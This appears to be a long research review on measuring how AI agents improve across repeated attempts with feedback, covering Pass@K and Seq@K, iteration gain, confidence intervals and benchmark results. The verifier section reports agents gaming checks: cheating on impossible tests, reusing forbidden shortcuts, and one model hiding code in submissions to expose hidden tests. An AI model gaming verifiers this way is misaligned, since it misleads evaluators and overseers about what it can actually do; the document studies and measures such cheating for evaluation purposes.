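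Kumar used Claude Code with a Claude Sonnet 4 model to write code for a controller that moved a simulated robot arm with one camera. The controller ran each attempt without the model. After each attempt, the model could read the controller's code, a log of how far the attempt had got, several measurements and a few images. It then wrote a new version of the code. If the new version didn't run, the harness went back to the previous one.

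The simplest task was to lift a cube. In the first attempt, the arm never got past the reaching phase, and the model traced this to an error of 2.5 centimetres in the estimated depth. In the second, the gripper pressed down as it closed and lost the cube, so the model made the gripper hold still while closing. The third attempt succeeded, as did four repeats with the cube in random positions.

The next task was to put a drinks can in a bin. The controller searched for a silver can, but the can appeared red in the camera image. After the model corrected this, the arm moved towards the bin, because the controller averaged the position of everything red and the bin had a red marker. The model then set it to use only the largest red area. The third attempt succeeded, as did all 20 repeats.

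Kumar reports 100% success on both tasks, but the evidence is much stronger for the can, which had 20 repeats, than for the cube, which had four. A controller that worked only half the time would succeed four times in a row about once in sixteen tries, but would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. The number of attempts is also unclear, because Kumar reports three model calls for the cube and two for the can, but describes two corrections and a success on the third attempt for both.

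Stacking one cube on another was harder. Every version up to version 6 failed, because the model kept tuning the arm's movements while the controller's estimates of the cubes' positions were off by 5 to 8 centimetres, when the task allowed about 2. The model then found a wrong sign in the calculation that turns image positions into positions in space, and an error in the camera's orientation. The success rate was 70% by version 10 and 91% by version 20.

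These corrections are Kumar's main argument for letting the agent revise code, since no change to the arm's speed or grip would have fixed the wrong sign. The sequence of diagnoses is good evidence that the agent used its failures. But Kumar didn't test clean restarts, so we don't know whether 20 revisions were better than 20 new programs. A fresh agent might have written the calculation correctly from the start.

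In the remaining failures on the stacking task, the gripper touched the lower cube and pushed it out of place. The model correctly identified this problem from the images but found no way to avoid it. Kumar also gave all three tasks to OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3, which solved none of them within the same number of iterations, so the method depends heavily on the model and harness.

### Choosing a verifier

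A pass is weak evidence of success if the verifier can pass failed attempts. Suppose the verifier for the cup task passes any attempt in which the gripper is closed and 20 centimetres above the table. It would pass an empty gripper. Retries give the agent more chances to benefit from such an error, even if it isn't looking for one. If a verifier wrongly passes 5% of failures, an agent that can't do the task at all has about a 40% chance of at least one pass in ten independent attempts.

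Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 verifiers for robots and found that verdicts that are easier to obtain and more frequent tend to be less informative about the task. Human judges are expensive, but they can look at whether the robot did what someone wanted. A written rule is easy to apply and repeatable, but it needs a good definition of success and accurate measurements. A trained model may misjudge scenes unlike its training data, and a robot's confidence in its own actions is only indirect evidence that it succeeded. One reasonable compromise is to use an automatic verifier for feedback during the trial and have a person check the successes afterwards.

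Agents can also exploit a verifier. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted their instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the models' average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and their average cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. Some of the gain on the ordinary tasks could therefore have come from cheating.

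Experimenters can make cheating harder. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also had less legitimate success. Making the tests read-only restored legitimate performance and stopped agents from editing them, although an agent could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. Letting agents stop and report a faulty task cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

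An agent that remembers earlier attempts can also reuse a way of cheating it found in them. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found that models playing a series of games often discovered a forbidden shortcut only after several games and then tended to use it again. This would look like learning to play if the trial recorded only wins and losses.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into the problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In some cases, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about the verifier, hiding code in them to reveal the hidden tests.

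| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. Discarding runs that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not call any of the three figures a robust measurement, and believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. An experimenter should therefore decide how to score cheating before seeing the results, and also publish the results under the other scoring methods.

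### What to report

Yen and colleagues point out that a Seq@K score is well defined only once we know how the experimenters ran the trial. Other researchers need at least the following to reproduce a result:

- **Model and harness:** exact versions, reasoning effort and randomness settings. Kumar's "claude-sonnet-4-x family" is too vague, whereas Ramabadran and colleagues list the versions of Codex and Claude Code.
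- **Task and reset:** the starting state, anything that varied between attempts, and any tasks the experimenters excluded.
- **Messages:** all prompts and feedback, including requests for reflection, and whether the author of the feedback could see the answers.
- **Memory:** what stayed in the context or in files after each failure.
- **Revision:** what the agent could change, and any plan or code it started with.
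- **Budget:** the limit, the stopping rule, whether repairs to crashed code counted as attempts, and the tokens, time and money used.
- **Verifier:** how it decided, how often people found it wrong, and how the experimenters scored cheating.
- **Results:** the outcome of every attempt, the number of trials, the results of clean restarts, and any departure from the planned procedure.

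## Calculating how much of the improvement comes from iteration

An agent that gets three attempts at every task will usually solve more tasks than an agent that gets one, even if it learns nothing from its failures. To measure how much those failures helped, we subtract the number of tasks it would have solved in three attempts with no memory of the earlier ones.

### Pass@K and Seq@K

Suppose a benchmark has N tasks, and an agent starting from a fresh context solves task i with probability pᵢ. It fails K independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − pᵢ)^K, so the share of tasks it should solve at least once is

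Pass@K = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K]

where the sum runs over all N tasks. The 68% in the cup example, for instance, is 1 − 0.75^4.

When the agent can see its earlier attempts, its chance of success may change after each failure. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that attempt t at task i succeeds if all the earlier ones failed. Then

Seq@K = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − sᵢ(1)) × (1 − sᵢ(2)) × … × (1 − sᵢ(K))]

Both formulas follow from Yen and colleagues' definition of each measure as the expected share of tasks with at least one passing attempt. If failures don't affect the agent, every sᵢ(t) equals pᵢ and the two measures are equal. The iteration gain, Seq@K minus Pass@K, is positive if failures and feedback help on balance, and negative if they hurt.

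An experimenter doesn't know pᵢ and has to estimate Pass@K from recorded runs. It is tempting to put each task's observed success rate into the formula, but this gives too low a figure on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an estimator without this bias. If c out of n recorded attempts at a task passed, the chance that K attempts drawn from the record include at least one pass is

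1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 3 passes in 10 attempts and K = 3, the estimator gives 71%, while 1 − 0.7^3 gives 66%.

Seq@1 should equal Pass@1, because the agent has no failure to learn from yet. In practice they can differ by chance or because the prompts differ. On an instruction-following benchmark with 30 tasks, Yen and colleagues recorded a Pass@1 of 43% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and a Seq@1 of 57%. The model's Seq@5 was 30 points above its Pass@5, but the sequential runs were 13 points ahead before the model received any feedback. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using the same recorded first attempts for both measures.

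### Splitting the gap between two models

A model's Seq@K is the sum of three quantities:

Seq@K = Pass@1 + (Pass@K − Pass@1) + (Seq@K − Pass@K)

A model's Seq@K is the sum of its first-attempt success, its gain from independent retries and its iteration gain. The gap between two models' Seq@K is therefore the sum of their differences in these three quantities.

In an invented example with K = 3, the old model has a Pass@1 of 30%, a Pass@3 of 45% and a Seq@3 of 47%. The new model scores 50%, 62% and 80% on the same measures.

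| Percentage points | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-attempt success | 30 | 50 | +20 |
| Gain from independent retries | 15 | 12 | −3 |
| Iteration gain | 2 | 18 | +16 |
| Seq@3 | 47 | 80 | +33 |

The new model leads by 33 points. Better first attempts account for 20 of them, and iteration accounts for another 16. The remaining term is −3 because the new model solves more tasks on its first attempt, which leaves fewer to solve by luck on later attempts. This does not mean that the new model is worse at retrying.

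Comparing the models' raw improvement understates the difference in their iteration gain, because raw improvement includes gains from retrying alone, which are larger for the old model. The old model improves by 17 points from its first attempt and the new one by 30, a difference of 13.

A strong model also has less room for an iteration gain, which can't exceed 100% minus Pass@K. The old model gained 2 of the 55 points available to it and the new one gained 18 of 38, so the new model is ahead in its share of available points as well as in points gained. The two measures can rank models differently. A model that goes from a Pass@K of 50% to a Seq@K of 60% gains more points than one that goes from 80% to 88%, but a smaller share of those available (20% against 40%). Readers can calculate both measures if the experimenters publish Pass@K and Seq@K.

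As the cup example showed, the iteration gain doesn't measure strategy revision alone. It is also a net figure, so an agent that learns from its failures on some tasks and gets stuck on others could have a gain of zero.

### A negative iteration gain

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) measured all the parts of this split with small coding models. The smallest, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% of 378 short programming tasks on its first attempt. When it could retry up to eight times and see its failed program and the test output, it solved 68.8%. Compared with not retrying, the feedback seems to add 12.2 percentage points.

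Verma also let the model retry the same failed tasks using only the original prompt, which brought the share of all tasks solved to 74.9%. Independent retries therefore added 18.3 points, and the iteration gain was −6.1 points. When the model saw its failed program and a notice that it was incorrect, but no test output, it again scored 68.8%. The loss therefore seems to come from having the failed program in the context, and the test output had no measurable effect.

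With a 7-billion-parameter model, the differences between the conditions were too small to distinguish from chance. Even that model is tiny by the standards of 2026, so Verma's results provide little evidence about whether large models have a negative iteration gain. But they show that a comparison without independent retries can give the wrong sign for the gain.

Verma used the same randomness setting for every retry, so the conditions differed only in what the model saw. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared self-repair without randomness to independent samples drawn with substantial randomness. That comparison can help in choosing between the two procedures, but it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

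The comparison should also include the compute used to reread earlier attempts. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compared repair with independent samples at equal sample budgets. Repair was not always better, especially at small budgets.

### How mixed difficulty can look like decline

The success rate falls from one attempt to the next even when the agent hasn't changed, because the easy tasks are solved first and drop out. Without fresh attempts for comparison, a falling rate therefore doesn't show that failures make the agent worse at later attempts.

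Suppose an agent solves 50 easy tasks 90% of the time and 50 hard tasks 10% of the time, with the same chances on every attempt. On the first attempt it solves an average of 45 easy tasks and 5 hard ones, or 50% of the total. That leaves 5 easy tasks and 45 hard ones. On the second attempt it solves an average of 4.5 of each, or 9 of the remaining 50 (18%).

| Attempt | Unsolved tasks at the start | Tasks solved | Success rate |
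|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 50 | 9 | 18% |
| 3 | 41 | 4.5 | 11% |
| 4 | 36.5 | 3.7 | 10% |

Huang (2026) works through the same mixture in *The Retry Tax* and gives a general formula. If the tasks that reach an attempt have an average chance of success m, with variance v between tasks, the average on the next attempt is m − v/(1 − m). Here m is 0.5 and v is 0.16, so the average falls by 0.32 to 0.18. It stays the same only if all the remaining tasks are equally hard for the agent.

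If an agent's chance of solving each task stays fixed, its expected success rate among unsolved tasks can't rise from one attempt to the next, because the variance in those chances can't be negative. A rise larger than random variation would explain therefore means that something is helping the agent. We can't interpret a fall until we know how much the tasks differ.

In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) report that most models lose 60 to 80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts. They fit an exponential curve to the effectiveness of successive attempts and treat the rate of decay as a property of the model. In the invented mixture, the agent's ability is constant, yet its success rate is 64% lower on the second attempt than on the first and 78% lower on the third. Mixed difficulty may not have caused the decline in their data, but they would need to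 rule it out before attributing the decline to the models.

Adnan and Kuhn also compared continued debugging with starting afresh, and reported that a well-timed fresh start can restore effectiveness. This comparison is better evidence that continued debugging does harm than the curve is, as long as both procedures continue from the same unsolved tasks.

### The context-contamination model

The context-contamination model, which dates from May 2026, explains a falling success rate by the failures themselves. An agent succeeds with probability p₀ from a clean context and with a lower probability p₁ on every attempt after a failure, because the failed attempt is still in its context. Its chance of success within K attempts is then

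1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

The formula uses the same p₀ and p₁ for every task, so it leaves no room for differences in difficulty.

The data for the model come from Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*. Verdent sells a coding agent, which it tested on 500 real software problems. The agent solved 76.1% of them on its first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. If every problem had a 76.1% chance of being solved on each independent attempt, three attempts would have solved 98.6%. The contamination model can explain the shortfall only if p₁ is about 0.113, which would mean that one failure cuts the agent's chance of success from 76% to 11%.

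That would be a very large effect, but the fit is not evidence for it. The first-attempt score fixes p₀, which leaves one free parameter to fit one remaining score. Any score between 76.1% and 98.6% would have fitted equally well.

Differences in difficulty between problems can produce the same scores without any contamination. Suppose the agent can never solve 18.8% of the problems and has a 93.7% chance of solving each of the others on any attempt. It would then solve 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. The two explanations predict different scores for other numbers of attempts.

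| Attempts allowed | Contamination | Some tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| 2 | 78.8% | 80.9% |
| 3 | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| 10 | 91.9% | 81.2% |

A score for two attempts would have been useful, but a difference of two points is only about ten problems. The explanations would be easy to distinguish with ten attempts. Verdent also doesn't specify whether the failed attempts stayed in the agent's context. It describes "up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but calls the result pass@3, which usually refers to independent attempts.

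Huang's data provide a better test because we know that no context carried over between attempts. Huang took four separate runs of another coding agent, OpenHands with GPT-5, on the same 500 problems and averaged the results over every possible order of the runs. The agent solved 59.7% of the problems with one attempt, 66.1% with two, 68.5% with three and 70.0% with four.

Fitting the contamination formula to the scores for one and three attempts gives a p₁ of about 0.116, almost the same as for Verdent. These runs couldn't have contaminated each other, yet the fitted value implies severe contamination. The fitted formula also gives 64.4% for two attempts, which is too low, and 72.2% for four, which is too high.

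Splitting the problems into impossible ones and equally easy ones also fits the OpenHands scores poorly, but adding a middle group makes the fit close. If the agent solves 57% of the problems 95% of the time, 16% of them 35% of the time and the remaining 27% never, the formula for Pass@K comes within 0.2 points of all four scores. This mixture has four free parameters for four numbers, so its fit is no more impressive than the contamination model's. But it assumes only that some problems are harder than others, which is true of any benchmark.

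Several studies of repeated sampling model difficulty as a continuous range. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) draws each task's difficulty from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and reproduces the Pass@K curves of various models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds a separate share of tasks that the model can't solve at all. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the way Pass@K grows with more attempts depends on how first-attempt success varies between problems. For example, in the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, Pass@2 is 59%, but calculating it from the 50% average alone would give 75%.

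Failed attempts can still contaminate later ones, and Verma's small models did worse with their failed programs in the context. That evidence came from retrying the same failed tasks with and without the failure in the context, and the scores from a single series of attempts can't replace that comparison.

### Comparing models on the same failures

Comparing how two models perform after a failure raises the same difficulty, because they fail different tasks. In the invented example, the old model fails 70 of 100 tasks on its first attempt and the new model fails 50. The new model has therefore already solved at least 20 of the tasks the old model has to retry. The new model has fewer tasks to retry, but they are probably harder.

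One remedy is to compare the models only on tasks that both failed. However, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) rightly treats difficulty as relative to the agent, so the same task can be harder for one model than for the other. Suppose the new model solves a task 90% of the time and the old one 10% of the time, and both happen to fail it. The new model will probably succeed on its second attempt, even if it has learned nothing. Each model therefore also needs fresh attempts at the shared tasks so that their iteration gains can be compared.

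The models' failures can also differ in how much they reveal, as they did in the driving experiment. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the related objection that experimenters can't choose what kind of failure to test when an evaluation relies on the agent's own runs. Giving every model the same recorded failure solves both problems.

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a benchmark with this design. Letta, a company that builds self-improving agents, had GPT-4o-mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on work at a computer's command line, and kept only the failed runs. It then started other models from the files and settings that a failed run had left behind. In one version, the new agent got no information about the earlier attempt. In another, it got a summary of the earlier agent's actions, and in the third, it got the full record.

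The models averaged 26.3% on Terminal-Bench from a clean start but 11.2% when they started from the failed runs. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best clean score, 34.8%, but came third after a failure. GPT-5 scored only 20.2% from a clean start but came first after a failure. *Recovery-Bench*, the paper on the same benchmark, concludes that resilience to a polluted context is a distinct measure of performance.

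If the 26.3% covers all of Terminal-Bench, part of the drop probably also comes from the choice of tasks, because those that GPT-4o-mini failed are probably harder than average. Even the change in ranking would be better supported if both rankings covered the same tasks. The comparison between the three versions avoids this problem. Models did worse with a summary than with the files alone, and worst with the full record.

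Recovery-Bench is also harder than retrying, because the agent has to fix what another agent's failed attempt left behind. To measure learning, an experimenter could restore the task to its starting state and give the agent only the transcript of the failure. The effect of seeing the failure is then the difference between each model's success rates with and without the transcript on the same tasks.

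A stronger model may learn little from a failed attempt by GPT-4o-mini, because the transcript may be full of mistakes the stronger model would never make. A model might also abandon another agent's plan more readily than its own. The best evidence would come from running the experiment both ways, with the same failed attempt for every model and with each model's own.

### Telling a fresh agent the facts

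Even a well-measured gain from iteration may come from information that any agent could have used. Yen and colleagues found an extreme case in their coding benchmarks, where the tests for 15 of 100 tasks called a function whose name was not in the prompt. An agent could pass these tasks only by guessing the name or reading it in the feedback.

In one of these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a function that checked several bank accounts for a negative balance. The feedback showed the function name the test used, so Sonnet renamed its function, kept the logic and passed. It used the feedback correctly but didn't change its strategy, and a fresh agent that knew the name might have passed on its first attempt. Yen and colleagues excluded such tasks from their main coding comparisons. If they had kept them, the iteration gain would have included improvement that came from repairing a faulty prompt.

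In less obvious cases, the experimenter can run more fresh attempts with the facts from the feedback added to the instructions. Suppose the new model in the invented example, which had a Pass@3 of 62% and a Seq@3 of 80%, reaches 74% in three fresh attempts with those facts. The facts alone are then enough to produce 12 of the 18 points of iteration gain. The other 6 points depend on something else in the failed attempts, such as having seen which approach didn't work.

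Someone has to decide what counts as a fact. "The cup stands on a raised mat" is clearly a fact, while "grasp the cup from above" is the strategy the agent was supposed to find. The source of the fact also matters. If the agent discovered the mat by lowering its gripper until it touched something, it deserves credit for the discovery, even though a fresh agent would do just as well once told about the mat.

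### The best score and the final score

Many control tasks have a continuous score instead of a pass or a fail, such as the distance a car drives or the time a pole stays balanced. Researchers often report the best score in a series, which can rise but never drop with more attempts. If a car's score on each attempt were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, with no learning, one attempt would average 50% and the best of three would average 75%.

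The final attempt's score isn't inflated in this way. If it is no better on average than the first attempt's score, the agent probably hasn't improved, however good its best attempt was. The final score also shows whether the agent broke something that worked, which matters when it hands over its last version and nobody checks the earlier ones. The best score is the right measure to use if the user can save every version and reliably identify the best.

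For this comparison, every trial has to run for its full number of attempts, because a trial that stops at its first success always ends on its best attempt.

### How certain the answer is

The iteration gain is the difference between two measurements, so comparing the gains of two models involves four measurements, each with its own error. If the 16-point difference in the invented example came from 100 tasks, with one series of attempts per task for each measurement, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be about 19 points, assuming the four results on each task were unrelated. The experimenters couldn't then rule out that the two models learn equally well. With 1,000 tasks, the margin would be about 6 points.

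In practice the margin is usually narrower, because a task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. To benefit from this, the analysis must keep each task's results together, usually with the bootstrap. The experimenter draws as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, and takes every result for each task drawn, from both models and both protocols. The experimenter then recalculates the difference in iteration gain and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of these differences is the 95% confidence interval.

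Treating attempts as independent would make the interval too narrow, because attempts at the same task resemble each other and later attempts depend on earlier ones. When an experiment has only one task, such as a single driving course, the experimenter should resample whole trials instead. Ramabadran and colleagues had one trial per model, so they could not calculate an interval this way.

Yen and colleagues resampled tasks in this way. On 40 coding tasks, they found that the gap between the best and worst model was 41 points wider under Seq@5 than under Pass@5, but the 95% interval was wide, from 12.5 to 52.5 points. Such intervals can also be too narrow. Huang tested several kinds of interval on simulated data with known answers. In 2 of 13 checks, the 95% intervals contained the true value in only 54 of 64 datasets, or 84%.

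## What benchmarks of revision under feedback have found

Yen and colleagues' Seq@K study (October 2026) covers 16 models and seven benchmarks, though no benchmark includes all the models. Each model made up to five attempts at a task, either independently (Pass@5) or with its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its context (Seq@5). The tasks include writing programs, following complicated instructions and answering medical questions, and every attempt is a piece of text.

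### How feedback changed the gaps between models

HumanEval Pro is a coding benchmark in which the model writes a simple function and then a harder one that builds on it. The gap between the best and worst of four models was 10.8 percentage points with five independent attempts and 51.7 points with feedback that showed the failed tests.

| Model | Pass@5 | Seq@5 with a bare verdict | Seq@5 with failed tests |
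|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

Each score is an average over three runs on 40 tasks. Gemini came last without feedback and second with it. Its iteration gain was 64 points, compared with 13 for Qwen. Someone choosing between these two models by Pass@5 would have picked Qwen, which did worse than Gemini when given feedback.

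However, the test feedback included up to two failed tests, each with the function call, the expected output and the program's actual output. The calls and expected outputs are examples of correct behavior, so a fresh agent given these examples in its instructions might have solved many of the tasks on its first attempt.

The bare verdict told the model only that its program had failed the hidden tests, yet it raised Sonnet's score by 26 points on HumanEval Pro and 17 on MBPP Pro, a similar benchmark. For DeepSeek and Qwen, it changed the score by at most 3.3 points. Yen and colleagues think Sonnet could work out why its code had failed. A simpler possibility is that a model may repeat the same mistake in independent attempts, but can try another reading of the task once it knows its first was wrong. Either way, Sonnet benefited from being told that it had failed, which makes this the study's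 best evidence of learning from failed attempts.

On AdvancedIF, a test of following complicated instructions, seven models all scored between 93% and 100% after feedback that gave a verdict on every requirement. The gap between the best and worst shrank from 33.3 points to 6.7, or only two of the 30 tasks. Sonnet rose from last place to a tie for first, but we can't tell whether the tied models are equally good at revising, because harder tasks might have separated them.

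### Why the final scores correlate and the gains don't

Yen and colleagues compared Pass@5 with Seq@5 across 26 model-benchmark pairs, excluding coding tasks. The rank correlation was +0.68, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. When they subtracted first-attempt success from each score, leaving only the gains from attempts two to five, the correlation fell to −0.08.

The final scores correlate partly because both include the first attempt. A model that solves 60% of the tasks immediately will score at least 60% on both measures, whatever it does afterwards. Pooling the benchmarks also raises the correlation, because AdvancedIF is easier than the other four. On AdvancedIF, every model had a Pass@5 of at least 50% and a Seq@5 of at least 93%. On the others, no model had a Pass@5 above 14% or a Seq@5 above 80%.

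Independent retries help when a model can already solve a task some of the time, but feedback can help even when the model would otherwise fail every time. On ten tasks that required applying an unfamiliar system of rules, Claude Opus 4.7 solved none in five independent attempts at each, but solved seven of the tasks when given feedback.

The correlation between a model's gain from independent retries and its gain from feedback is −0.08, which is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The 95% interval runs from −0.47 to +0.31, and in 11 of the 26 pairs the independent retries added nothing. On AdvancedIF, nearly every model finished near 100%, so the gain from feedback mostly measures how low a model started. Even so, a model's gain from independent retries is a poor predictor of its gain from feedback.

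Yen and colleagues simulated using each metric to choose one of the four coding models after trying them on ten HumanEval Pro tasks. Models chosen by Pass@5 had an average success rate of 70.8% on other tasks with feedback, compared with 96.8% for models chosen by Seq@3. Choosing by Seq@3 also cost less, at $0.81 per choice instead of $1.02.

### What the critic knew

In some experiments, another language model, or a second call to the same one, acted as a critic and commented on the failed attempt. Some critics could read the rubric, the list of requirements that decides whether an answer passes. Yen and colleagues measured the effect on DKR, a benchmark of reasoning with specialist knowledge. They took the requirements that a model's first answer had missed and counted how many its best later answer met.

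| What the model received | Missed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| A bare verdict | 34.4% |
| Comments from a critic without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Comments from a critic with the rubric | 73.8% |

Independent attempts with no feedback met more than a third of the missed requirements, because answers vary and the measure counts only the best one. Neither a bare verdict nor a critic without the rubric measurably improved on this. The critic with the rubric did, so most of the gain on DKR depended on information that the model couldn't have got from its own failure.

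Some of that information would be very hard to guess. In one task, the model had to act as a strength coach for women, and the user was a 20-year-old on a men's netball team. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly refused to write a training plan but failed because the rubric required it to give the user's gender as the reason. DeepSeek reworded its refusal on every attempt but kept citing the netball team, and it never passed, even with a critic that had read the rubric.

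The DKR scores therefore measure how well a model uses expert comments, which is a useful ability at work. Opus 4.7 scored 7% with independent attempts and 50% with such comments. But when the feedback was a verdict without comments, six models gained an average of only 1 point on the same benchmark.

### When the gains arrive and how revisions fail

On 30 DKR tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved one on its first attempt and six more on its second, but only one more after that. GPT-5.2 also solved one on its first attempt, had solved four in total after three attempts, and solved five more on the fourth. Gemini was well ahead after two attempts (23% against 10%), but GPT-5.2 was ahead by one task after five.

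A model's pattern can change with the test setup. Qwen3.6 Max made 20% of its total gain on the first retry in this comparison, but at least 50% in two runs with a different critic, grader and prompt. The models compared here also had different critics, so the differences between them may not be due to the models alone.

Models can also waste retries by resubmitting a program that just failed. On the coding tasks, exact copies of the failed program made up 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions, 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's, and none of Sonnet's or Gemini's. In the bank-account task that Sonnet solved by renaming a function, Qwen submitted its original program in four of five attempts. In the other attempt, its response identified the mismatched names but attributed them to a copying error in the task and kept the old name. Copying can't fully explain weak gains, because DeepSeek nearly always changed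 its program and still gained far less than Sonnet or Gemini.

Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 842 revisions by how fully they met the requests in the feedback. It classified 22% as meeting none of the requests, 34% as meeting some and 44% as meeting all. A second Claude model checked a sample and agreed with 80% of the classifications. The exact shares are uncertain because a model made the classifications and several of the models under test were also Claude models.

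Even a revision that meets every request can fail, because it may break something that was right before. GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast under 18 requirements and wrote its own feedback while it could see the rubric. Its first answer missed four requirements, and the next three missed three, two and one. The fifth answer fixed the last remaining problem, an unflagged generalisation about a group of people. But it also suggested rewrites for content that it should have referred to someone else, which broke a requirement the fourth answer had met. Pass-or-fail scoring would record all five answers as failures, although the number of missed requirements fell from four to one. Revisions broke programs in this way less often than they broke answers to the DKR and AdvancedIF tasks, probably because those tasks have many separate requirements.

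How the harness keeps earlier attempts also affects success. When Yen and colleagues replaced them with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and by 6 to 7 points on DKR and a benchmark of research questions. It changed by less than 2 points on coding and AdvancedIF. One likely reason for the drops is that a model revising a long answer needs the exact wording that already met the other requirements, and a summary loses it. The HealthBench result comes from only two models, so it may not hold for others.

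### Absolute and relative gains

The apparent size of an improvement can depend on the scale used to measure it. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 combinations of a model and a harness on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels. The levels are different assignments within one job, such as identifying which bug fixes a chip design needs and later adapting and testing those fixes. An agent has to pass each level to reach the next.

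In the first trial, the agents could submit once per level and got no diagnostic feedback. In the second trial, a separate run through the whole benchmark, an agent that failed a level learned which rubric category it had failed and could submit once more. Across the 17 combinations, the median increase in the share of levels completed was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 had the best score in both trials, but Claude Sonnet 5 gained more, going from 27.0% to 40.2% while Opus went from 42.2% to 47.7%.

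The median gain after feedback was larger at level 2 than at level 5 in percentage points (7.5 versus 3.3), but smaller relative to the pass rates in the first trial (22.5% versus 75%). For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash in the OpenClaw harness passed level 2 on 29 tasks in the first trial and 39 in the second, an increase of about a third. It passed level 5 on three tasks in the first trial and seven in the second, more than twice as many.

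Small improvements multiply when an agent has to pass every level. An agent that becomes 11% more likely to pass each level will pass the first two about 23% more often and all five about 69% more often. These figures are close to the medians, so roughly the same improvement at every level could explain both, and the large relative gain at level 5 doesn't mean that the agents learned more there.

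None of these gains is an iteration gain, because Zhao and colleagues didn't give the agents a second submission without feedback. The results also vary by chance from run to run. DeepSeek V4 Pro in the Hermes-Agent harness passed level 1 on 68 tasks in the first trial but only 67 in the second, even though it had an extra try at each task. The number of whole tasks it completed rose from 5 to 16. That increase is probably too large to be chance alone, but one run of each kind isn't enough to show how much of it was due to feedback.

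### Why a later attempt can be worse

An agent's last attempt is often not its best. In *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), agents designed training data for another language model. After each round, the agent saw how well the newly trained model did and could design a different dataset. The agent's own weights stayed fixed.

Four agents each had one main run on each of six benchmarks, for 24 runs in total. In 14 runs, a later attempt beat the first. In 23, the agent continued after first reaching its highest score of the run; 18 of these ended below that score and five ended level with it.

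The median run had between four and five valid attempts. If the order of attempts made no difference, the last attempt would have set a new best in roughly one run in four or five. It did so in only one of the 24. However, the agents could decide when to stop, and every run ended before its 16-hour limit. An agent that keeps revising until revisions no longer help will nearly always finish below its best, so the result does not by itself show that later revisions did harm.

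The best score in a run also tends to be partly luck. On a set of science questions, Claude Sonnet 5's chosen version scored 64% during the search and 52% when Meng and colleagues tested it again on the same questions. A final attempt that scores a few points below the best one may therefore be just as good. Such a drop is a strong reason to save earlier versions, but only weak evidence that the agents got worse at revising.

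Stopping a run early can also hide later improvement. On competition mathematics problems, Sonnet 5 scored 15% or less on its first eight valid attempts, then 55% on the ninth. Its later attempts scored between 47.5% and 55.8%. Someone who had stopped the run after five attempts would have concluded that the agent couldn't learn from its failures.

Scores can improve with each attempt and still be lower than they were before any training. In a separate experiment, an agent running on Kimi K2.6 tried to train the same Kimi model to be better at repairing software. The trained model's scores rose from 8% to 22% over several attempts, but the model had scored 33% before any training. The 22% came from a training run that the agent had deliberately made so slight that it barely changed the model. Much of the agent's progress by then came from undoing the damage caused by its earlier training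 recipes.

### Revision without outside feedback

In all the studies so far in this section, the agent was told that it had failed or how well it had done. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave no such feedback. Models and people answered a question, then saw an earlier answer and could keep or change it. The main experiments used older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

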